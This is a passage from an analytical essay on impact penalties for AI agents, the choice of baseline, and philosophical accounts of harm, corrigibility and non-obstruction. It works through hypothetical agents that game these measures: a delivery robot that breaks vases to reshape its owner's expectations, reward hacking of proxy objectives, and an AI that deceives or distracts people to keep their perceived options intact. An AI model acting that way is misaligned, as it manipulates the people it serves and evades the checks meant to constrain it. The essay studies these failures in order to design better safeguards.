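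The robot doesn't need to speak, because she also learns from what it does. Suppose she has seen nine careful deliveries, and always expects breakages at the rate that she has observed so far. If the robot now takes the shortcut every time, and the penalty counts only losses compared with her forecast, the results are:

| Vase | Her forecast that it will break | Average penalty | Net gain from the shortcut |
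|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0% | 4.00 | −1.00 |
| 2nd | 10% | 3.60 | −0.60 |
| 4th | 25% | 3.00 | 0 |
| 8th | 44% | 2.25 | +0.75 |
| 20th | 68% | 1.29 | +1.71 |

By the eighth vase, the robot has made up its early losses, so an agent that plans far enough ahead would start breaking vases to get her used to it. The result would be even worse if pleasant surprises also counted as deviations, because sparing the 20th vase in the table would then incur an average penalty of 2.71, more than twice the penalty for breaking it.

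An expectation baseline can miss a real harm, as it did with the man who robs a shop every Friday. When the baseline is used in a penalty, this gives the robot an incentive to create expectations that let it do harm without being penalized. The initial inaction baseline doesn't have this weakness, because it depends on how things stood when the agent started, which the agent can't later change. The stepwise baseline is less secure, as the accelerating car shows.

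A designer could record the resident's expectations before switching the robot on and never update the record. The robot couldn't influence the record, but the record would have gaps. For example, the resident has probably never considered what the robot should do if the door handle comes off. To get a penalty in every situation, the designer would have to fill in what the resident would expect the robot to do in each one. The completed record would give an action for every state, which makes it a policy. The designer would then no longer have to consult the resident, and the baseline would be much like Turner's simple default policy.

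### Departing from a reference policy

Developers of language models already use a baseline of this sort. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a model to score well on a second model's predictions of what people prefer, and they subtract a penalty from that score for departing from the original model's behaviour.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, developed a theory of why this works. A designer usually can't write down the true reward $R$, and so uses a proxy that seems to track it. In their traffic example, the true goal is to reduce total commuting time and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated as long as cars behave roughly as people drive. Laidlaw and colleagues call the policy that produces this ordinary behaviour the base policy, and they define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and ending up with less true reward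 than the base policy:

$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$$

Here $J$ is the average reward that a policy earns over time, with later rewards counting for less. In the traffic example, the base policy comes from a common model of human driving, so the comparison doesn't involve comatose drivers or empty roads.

They also changed the penalty to compare occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy reaches a given state and takes a given action there. The usual penalty compares how likely each policy is to take each action. The difference matters for delayed effects. A robot that leaves the door open has taken only one unusual action, but it may then spend the rest of the day in a world with a broken vase.

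Their penalty uses the chi-squared divergence instead of the usual Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\chi^2(\mu_{\pi} \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}}) = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_{\pi}(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1$$

where $\mu$ is the occupancy measure. To see the difference, suppose the base policy leaves the door open on 1% of trips, and compare only how often each policy does this. For a new policy that leaves it open on 2% of trips, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is about 0.004 and the chi-squared divergence about 0.010. If the new policy leaves it open on half of all trips, they are about 1.6 and 24. The chi-squared penalty therefore grows much faster as rare behaviour becomes common.

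The right weight on the penalty depends on how good the proxy is. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work and uses the same kind of reference policy, gives the weight as

$$\lambda = \sigma \sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy. With a correlation of 0.6, the weight is 0.8σ, and with a perfect correlation it is zero. Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and human feedback. In each case, training with occupancy measures gave better results on the true reward, which the agents never saw. Penalties on actions were hard to tune in some environments.

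A reference policy is well-defined in the sense a penalty needs, because a designer can run it and see what it does. But choosing one already involves a judgement about acceptable behaviour. If the reference robot always leaves the door open, a new robot can do the same without a penalty. Harm that the reference policy does routinely goes unpenalized, just as expected harm did under Shah's baseline. Unlike with that baseline, though, the new robot can't change the reference policy to suit itself.

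Other recent proposals keep a no-op. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses attainable utility preservation for an agent that can't observe the whole world. "Corrigible" means that people can correct the agent or shut it down. In the one-round version, the no-op is not something that the agent can actually do. It is a symbol for leaving the world exactly as it is, so the baseline is what the agent believes about the world just before it acts. The penalty is

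$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big|\, \mathbb{E}_{b}[u_i] - \mathbb{E}_{b'}[u_i] \,\big|$$

where $b$ and $b'$ are the agent's beliefs before and after the action, and $u_1, \dots, u_k$ are auxiliary measures, such as whether the off-switch works.

This is close to the current-state baseline that Turner warned about, but Nayebi doesn't rely on it to make the agent accept shutdown. Low impact ranks fourth of five goals, below waiting for a human decision, keeping the off-switch working and telling the truth, and above the task itself. The weights ensure that the lower goals can't outweigh the highest one. For instance, with weights of 8, 6, 4, 3 and 1, waiting for permission is worth 16 points more than acting without it, while the impact penalty can never exceed 3. The baseline can therefore have flaws that would be dangerous if it were the agent's only safeguard.

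Tests of language-model agents can sometimes avoid the need to choose a baseline. HarvestBench tests for one harm that its designers chose in advance, so it doesn't need a general account of what would have happened otherwise. A general penalty still needs such an account. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) returns to the stepwise form of attainable utility preservation, with one action designated as the baseline. It replaces the value functions with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the penalty's weight during operation to limit how often undesirable outcomes occur over the long run.

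This makes the result depend less on choosing a good initial weight, but it can't make up for every fault in the baseline. In the door example, the stepwise penalty is the same whether or not the robot closes the door behind it. If the weight rises above 2.5, the robot has no reason to open the door, so the vase is safe but the robot never goes to the store.

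## Can an ill-defined baseline still guide intuition?

Krakovna and Shah agreed that his baseline might not need to be well-defined to be a good source of intuition about what feels impactful to people. Neither said what makes a source of intuition good.

An ill-defined baseline could predict what people will call impactful, or explain why they say so. It could also supply test cases that any proposed measure should get right, and guide someone who is writing a formal definition.

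Supplying test cases takes less precision than prediction, explanation or formal definition. In the thread, Shah's example of comatose drivers persuaded Krakovna to stop calling stepwise inaction the natural choice. He only needed to know that a commuter expects other drivers to stay awake, not how likely she thinks a crash is or when she forms that expectation.

### Where every reading agrees

Nobody can say exactly how much hair a man has to lose before he is bald, but a man with no hair is bald wherever we draw the line. Supervaluation, a method the philosopher Kit Fine applied to vague words in the 1970s, generalizes this idea. A vague statement is true if it is true on every reasonable way of making it precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

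To apply the rule to Shah's baseline, let $B$ be the reasonable readings of "what the person expected", and let $\Theta$ be the reasonable cut-offs for a big impact. If $I_b(e)$ is the size of an event's impact on reading $b$, then the event has a big impact when

$$I_b(e) \ge \theta \quad \text{for every } b \in B \text{ and every } \theta \in \Theta$$

It doesn't have a big impact when $I_b(e) < \theta$ for every $b$ and $\theta$. In all other cases there is no verdict.

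Suppose that a delay starts to count as big somewhere between 5 and 20 minutes. A reading can take "expected" to mean a forecast, or what the person thinks she has a right to. The cases from earlier sections then come out as follows:

| Event | Impact on the different readings | Big impact? |
|---|---|---|
| Another driver drives normally | Between nothing and three seconds saved | No |
| A driver falls asleep and causes a crash | 45 minutes lost, to within three seconds | Yes |
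| A friend who is often late arrives at half past one | 9 minutes lost going by his record, 30 going by his message | No verdict |
| The van double-parks as usual | Nothing lost next to a forecast, 10 minutes next to a clear street | No verdict |

Even if a commuter gives the crash a one-in-a-thousand chance, her expectation is vague by only three seconds, which is far too little to matter. In the example of the late friend, the vagueness covers most of the range in which people would change their minds.

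The best case for the thesis is that a vague baseline can give firm answers about clear cases and also predict which cases people will find unclear. If we asked several hundred people about these four events, they should mostly agree about the drivers and disagree, or say "it depends", about the friend and the van. If they agreed just as much about the friend, then the baseline would be vague but people's sense of what is impactful would not.

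Krakovna and Shah can also judge the drivers without first settling which baseline is natural. For a single driver, the garage baseline gives almost the same answers as Shah's, so adding it to the reasonable readings changes neither verdict.

But much depends on which baselines count as reasonable. If we also admitted the stepwise inaction baseline, we would no longer have a verdict on normal driving, because each driver saves the commuter 45 minutes by staying awake. We can't exclude that baseline just because it gives a silly answer about driving, and then cite driving as a success for the remaining baselines. A better reason to exclude it here is that no commuter expects the drivers around her to go comatose, so it isn't a reading of "what the human expected".

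Tolerating vagueness doesn't help with the shopkeeper's daughter, whom the same man robs every Friday. This week's robbery leaves her $50 worse off than if he had left her alone, but no worse off than she forecast, since she expected to be robbed. The rule therefore doesn't settle whether he does something serious to her, though few people would hesitate to say that he does. If we admit only forecasts as baselines, the rule wrongly implies that he does nothing serious to her.

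### The same trouble with harm

Philosophers of harm have tried to make a similar comparison precise. According to the counterfactual comparative account, as Hanna states it in *Harm* (2015), an event harms someone overall if she would be better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't occur. On this account, this Friday's robbery harms the daughter whatever she expected, because she would be $50 better off without it.

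Other cases are harder. Suppose a stranger thinks about giving you £100 and decides to keep it. You would have been better off if he hadn't made that decision, so the account seems to imply that he harmed you, though he only failed to benefit you. Philosophers call this the omission problem.

The preemption problem arises when one event causes a result that another event would otherwise have caused. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe a military drone that has to choose whether to bomb a camp. One of two neighbouring camps holds refugees, and the other holds rebels who are about to kill them all. The drone mistakes the refugees for the rebels and bombs them. If it hadn't, the rebels would have killed them. The refugees are therefore no worse off than they would have been, so on the comparative account the drone didn't harm them, although almost everyone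 would say that it did.

In another example, a coach loses his temper and chokes a man called Phil. The coach has been learning to manage his anger, and without those lessons he would have dismembered Phil. If the coach would have dismembered Phil had he not choked him, Phil is better off for having been choked.

The philosopher Ben Bradley thought the comparative account was the most plausible one available, but that these two problems were fatal to it. Beckers and colleagues quote him as calling harm a "Frankensteinian jumble", and he wanted to replace it with better-behaved notions. Hanna defended the account against both problems. A later paper, also called *Harm*, argues that Hanna's defence fails and that the two problems have the same root.

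Alastair Norcross proposed in 2005 that the alternative we compare an act with depends on the context of the conversation. If Phil's friends are discussing how coaches ought to behave, the alternative is a coach who doesn't use force, and choking Phil harmed him. If a therapist is reviewing the coach's progress, the alternative may be what the coach would have done a year ago. Lewis treated the question of which weapons Caesar would have used in Korea in much the same way.

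In *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, Thieme gives context a more specific role. Thieme argues that the comparative account goes wrong by judging every act by the same criterion. On the revised account, a situation raises a question about what is good for someone, and only some possible acts are directly relevant to that question. Simply naming the alternative may not be enough, as Carlson (2018) tentatively argues that a contrastive version of the comparative account doesn't help much.

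People still use the word "harm" despite these problems. Beckers and colleagues counted over 25 references to "harm" or "harmful" in the proposal for the European Union's AI Act. Doctors promise to avoid harm and courts assess it, mostly in cases where any sensible comparison gives the same answer. To that extent, the precedent supports Krakovna's suggestion. It gives less reason to hope that a theory will follow if enough people think about examples, since Bradley considered the examples carefully and concluded that there was no single notion of harm for a theory to describe.

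### Who picks the default?

Two groups of computer scientists responded to this literature with definitions that a machine could use. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) begins with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover on their own. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both treatments therefore have an 80% survival rate, but Richens and colleagues say doctors prefer treatment 1 because it kills no one.

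Their definition captures the difference by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a default action $\bar{a}$. If the agent takes action $a$ and the outcome is $y$, the harm is

$$h(a, y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar{a}} = y^* \mid a, y)\, \max\big(0,\, U(\bar{a}, y^*) - U(a, y)\big)$$

Here $U$ is how good the result is for the patient, and $Y_{\bar{a}}$ is the outcome the same patient would have had under the default. (The full definition also accounts for the patient's circumstances.) The formula counts only cases where the patient would have done better under the default. If the default is no treatment, treatment 1 causes no harm. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have recovered without it, so its expected harm is 0.1.

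Counting benefits in the same way, treatment 1 saves 30% of patients who would otherwise have died, and treatment 2 saves 40%. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both treatments, which is why an agent that looks only at survival rates can't tell them apart. Richens and colleagues therefore subtract the harm from the utility, with a weight $\lambda$:

$$V = U - \lambda h$$

This has the same form as an impact penalty, and it needs a default just as a penalty needs a baseline. Richens and colleagues say that the natural default for measuring a medicine's harm may be a placebo, while for a negligent decision it is standard clinical practice. Now suppose that treatment 2 is standard practice at some hospital, and that a patient's response to one treatment tells us nothing about the response to the other. The deaths that count as harm, per 1,000 patients, are:

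| Default | Harm from treatment 1 | Harm from treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 100 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 160 |
| Treatment 2 | 160 | 0 |

With $\lambda$ at 0.5 and no treatment as the default, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75. With treatment 2 as the default, treatment 1 scores 0.8 − 0.08 = 0.72 and treatment 2 scores 0.8. An algorithm that maximises this score would change its recommendation when the default changes, even though the drugs and the patients are the same.

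Beckers and colleagues define harm relative to a default utility, which is a level of well-being rather than an action. An event harms someone if it causes their utility to be lower than the default. Their technical definition of "causes" handles the drone case because it lets us hold some facts as they actually were, including that the rebels killed no one. With that fact fixed, the refugees would have lived if the drone hadn't bombed them, so the bombing caused their deaths. If the default utility is that of being alive, the bombing also harmed them.

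That result depends on the choice of default. Someone could set the default at the utility of people whom the rebels were certain to kill, and the harm would disappear again. Beckers and colleagues accept that the default can depend on context and that people may disagree about it, and they call this a feature of their definition. They treat the debate over whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending her life as a disagreement about the right default.

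They interpret a dispute over a brain scan in a similar way. A hospital's AI system, which is more accurate overall than human readers, misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares his death with what would probably have happened if a human had read the scan. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, and that one should compare his death only with outcomes possible under that policy.

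So both definitions leave the modeller to choose the default. In Richens and colleagues' definition, the modeller chooses an action or policy, and then needs a causal model to work out what it would have led to. In Beckers and colleagues' definition, the modeller directly chooses a level of well-being, which could be an expectation, an entitlement or the result of doing nothing. Either definition would give a well-defined answer about the shopkeeper's daughter once someone had decided whether she starts from $0 or from −$50. Both make the dependence on context explicit by confining it to this one choice. That helps the family and the hospital see what they disagree about, but it doesn't settle who is right.

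### Fitting the baseline to the verdict

The freedom to set the baseline helps people locate a disagreement, but it also makes a theory easy to protect. If the woman at lunch says her friend's lateness ruined her day, we can say she had believed his message. If she says she hardly noticed, we can say she was going by his record. Shah's baseline fits either answer, so her answer is no evidence for it. A definition of harm that handles every example in the literature raises the same worry if its user may set the default separately for each example.

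Supervaluation offers some protection, provided that we list the reasonable readings before we ask for anyone's verdict. Suppose researchers list the readings of two rival baselines and then describe 20 events to a panel. The first baseline yields a firm verdict on 12 events, and 10 of those verdicts match the panel's. The second yields a firm verdict on 18, and 12 match. The first matches the panel more often when it yields a verdict (83% against 67%), but it leaves eight events undecided, while the second leaves only two. Both agreement and coverage matter, because a baseline that left every event undecided would never be wrong but would be useless.

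Explaining a judgment takes more than predicting it. If the commuter finds the crash impactful *because* she expected the driver to stay awake, then she would find it less impactful if she had expected him to fall asleep. Most of the cases in the table can't test this, since the garage baseline gives the same answers about the drivers without relying on expectations. We need pairs of cases with the same delay where only the expectation differs, such as the commuter with the radio and the commuter without one. A vague baseline can pass that test, because we only have to know that one commuter's expectation was much worse than the other's.

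### The person it happens to and the agent that does it

Shah later gave less weight to such intuitions because they take the point of view of the person affected rather than that of the agent.

The two points of view differ whenever the person doesn't know what has happened. Suppose the delivery robot breaks a vase in the attic and the resident never goes up there. She gets no news, so on Turner's account she feels no impact, but a designer would want the robot to lose the full 4 points.

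A reader of Turner's post *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* saw a more serious problem. Some people believe in ghosts and care whether the ghosts are happy. If an AI is supposed to preserve how well these people think they can do, it can succeed by convincing them that the ghosts are delighted. Turner agreed and added an example in which a clever AI foresees that a person will soon realise they are about to drive off a cliff. The realisation would lower the person's estimate of how well they can do, so the AI distracts them.

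We could instead ask how the resident *would* feel on learning about the vase, or the driver on learning about the cliff. This gives the right answer in both cases, but it adds another counterfactual, for which someone has to decide how much to tell them and when. If they had known everything from the start, nothing would be news to them, and Shah's result about perfect foresight would apply.

Shah's discount does not affect his narrower claim. The driver approaching the cliff feels nothing, so an account of what feels impactful should reflect that. The discount does weaken the step from those feelings to a formal definition for a penalty, because an agent that optimises what people feel has a reason to control what they find out.

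### Test cases or the meaning of a word

Another commenter on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* doubted that Turner should have begun with feelings. The commenter thought Turner seemed to be analysing the English word "impact", and would have started with situations in which an AI might have an undesirably high impact and looked for what they have in common.

Turner replied that he chose the order mostly for exposition. He thought people's intuitions about impact were surprisingly clear-cut and led naturally to what we want from a low-impact AI, which is that it should have no incentive to wreck our ability to get what we want. He already knew this line of thought would account for the test cases. He said that if the intuitions had been garbage, he would have taken a different approach, perhaps starting from test cases.

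He also objected to starting there, because people who haven't agreed on what they want may mix up different concerns. Someone might say that a low-impact agent should do something only because agents that do it tend to be safer. For example, one person may include the off-switch test because an agent that can't be switched off has gained a great deal of power over us, and another because any safe agent should accept being switched off, whether or not that has anything to do with impact. Although both would accept this test, they might disagree about the next one.

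That is a fair point about method, but the first half of the reply depends on the intuitions being clear. They are clear for the supernova and the traffic jam, but Turner and his readers reported opposite feelings about the taxi driver's address and the vanished alien planet. His approach therefore seems safest for cases where everyone already agrees, which are also the cases the commenter would have collected as tests.

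Krakovna's door and Shah's comatose drivers became test cases because somebody noticed that a formula's result felt wrong. In practice, people use a rough idea of impact to think of cases that expose faults in a formula, and the idea doesn't have to be well-defined for this to work. It does have to be stable enough that people don't change their verdict on a case once they see the formula's result.

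Some readers cared more about how an AI could use the idea of impact than about what impact means. One said that if impact is a change in how well people can get what they want, an AI has to understand human values in detail before it can avoid having a big impact. The commenter couldn't see what a theory of impact would add once researchers had made enough progress on giving AI that understanding. Another replied that slight errors in a penalty's auxiliary goals probably wouldn't be catastrophic, though a slight error in the goal an agent pursues could be.

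### A world where nobody switches the AI on

In 2020, Turner used a counterfactual baseline purely to clarify a concept. Researchers often say that they want an AI to be corrigible, and Turner asked what people would gain from this. His answer was a property that he called non-obstruction. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals $S$ if switching it on doesn't leave people worse placed to achieve any of them:

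$$V_P(\text{on}) \ge V_P(\text{off}) \quad \text{for every goal } P \in S$$

$V_P$ is how well people would achieve goal $P$ if they wanted it and acted accordingly. The goals are hypothetical because nobody can say exactly what people want.

Turner illustrated the idea with a small game. If the human leaves the AI off, they can choose donuts or dogs. If they switch it on, the AI chooses pancakes, donuts or dogs, and the game ends. An AI that always picks pancakes helps anyone who likes pancakes best and obstructs everyone who prefers donuts or dogs. A calculator obstructs nobody, and neither does an AI that gives people a lot of money and shuts itself off, at least if they can be trusted to spend the money on what they want.

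Letting people correct the AI is then one way to make it non-obstructive. It isn't sufficient, since the AI might act too quickly for anyone to correct it. It also isn't necessary, because an AI that nobody could correct wouldn't obstruct anyone if it hid somewhere and did nothing important.

"Off" is no better defined here than "doing nothing" was in the hospital ward example. Turner acknowledged that a friendly AI would count as obstructive if switching it on accidentally set off a nuclear bomb through a long chain of events. And if a hostile AI was going to kill everyone soon anyway, another AI that killed them first would not count as obstructive, as in the example of the drone and the rebels. He said that such cases concern what actually results from switching the AI on, and that what it was trying to do is a separate question. He also suggested measuring people's success over some reasonable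 period, such as a year, which adds another choice.

A reader raised the more basic objection that people may use their freedom badly when the AI is off. Suppose they can't yet tell whether they want $P$ or $Q$, and are about to commit to a plan that is perfect for $Q$ but only 40% as good as possible for $P$. If the AI pointed this out, they would switch to a plan that is 99% as good as possible for $Q$ and 95% as good as possible for $P$. Almost anyone would want to be told. But telling them would lower their success at $Q$ from 100% to 99%, so a strictly non-obstructive AI could not do it.

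After they talked, Turner suggested allowing a small margin, so that switching the AI on has to preserve only, for example, 98% of what people could otherwise attain. The AI may then speak up, because doing so preserves 99%. The reader agreed that this would handle the likely cases.

Turner's main reply was that he had never offered non-obstruction as a rule for an AI to follow. He thought of it as a way to understand why we want corrigibility, and said it was no more a plan for solving alignment than Kepler's laws are a plan for getting to the moon. He granted that leaving one AI off might lead people to switch on another that destroys the world, but thought this was a silly baseline for conceptual analysis.

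As in Krakovna's offer to Shah, the baseline can stay vague as long as everyone using it interprets "off" sensibly. The vague baseline still showed that an AI can be harmless without being correctable, and vice versa, because there are examples that give the same result under any sensible definition of "off". Defining "off" more precisely would not have fixed the problem with the silent AI, so Turner had to change the inequality.

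A rough concept can also be studied formally. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) analyse non-obstruction mathematically, along with a variant of corrigibility they call shutdown instructability. They show that shutdown instructability implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the user. Shah was less enthusiastic about non-obstruction. He thought it a useful aim if the danger comes from AI systems that maximise the wrong objective, but he didn't much like that picture of the danger.

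### Is removing confusion worth the effort?

Buck Shlegeris had little hope for impact measures when he discussed them with Shah on the Future of Life Institute podcast. He said that using them means trying to run an agent through "extremely essentially fuzzy concepts". He expected that, whatever definition researchers chose, an AI would either find a way around it or be useless. He compared the approach to adding edge detectors to an image classifier to make it harder to fool, which he thought was backwards.

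Shah conceded that an agent that optimises perfectly can get round a written formula for impact. But he thought that grabbing resources and power was plainly different from the normal things people want an AI to do, and he wouldn't be shocked if researchers could separate the two in practice. This is a good reply only if the AI mostly meets clear cases like these, and the agents in the earlier experiments searched for unclear ones whenever the penalty let them.

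After reading the interview, Turner said he shared much of the pessimism about using impact measures, but not the pessimism about researching them. He didn't have a good explanation of how they would work in a very capable system, or of how to get everyone to use them. He was working on them for what he called deconfusion. He kept getting surprising experimental results, and the research had led him to a formal account of why so many different goals give an agent a reason to seek power. He also thought the ideal behind impact measures was fairly clear, even if there turned out to be no clean way to implement it.

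Others had given him reasons for doubt when he asked. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expected AI to make the world change faster and faster, with people gradually losing control of it. He asked in what sense a terrible outcome would then involve more impact than a good one. This problem affects intuitions as well as formulas. When everything is changing quickly, people may have no settled expectations for an AI to depart from, and "what would have happened anyway" may be close to meaningless. The driving example is easy to judge because traffic tomorrow will be much like traffic today.

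One researcher gave a more favourable answer, though he doubted that solving impact separately would bring him any closer to solving alignment. Working through relative reachability had shown him how much a statistical measure on states depends on a description of the world that already reflects human values. That is a real gain in understanding, even if relative reachability never works as a safeguard. It is harder to say how much such gains help someone like Shlegeris, who wants to know what to build.

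As an alternative, Shlegeris suggested asking people to rate how sketchy an AI's plans are and having the AI avoid the ones they rate badly. Nobody would have to define impact or choose a baseline, but the raters would still be comparing each plan with something, whether an ordinary day, what they expected of the AI, or what would happen if it did nothing, without saying which. The choice of comparison wouldn't matter for a plan to seize a power station. For plans where these comparisons would lead to different ratings, the result would depend on the wording of the question, and an AI that learned from the ratings would have the most room to do as it liked in those cases.
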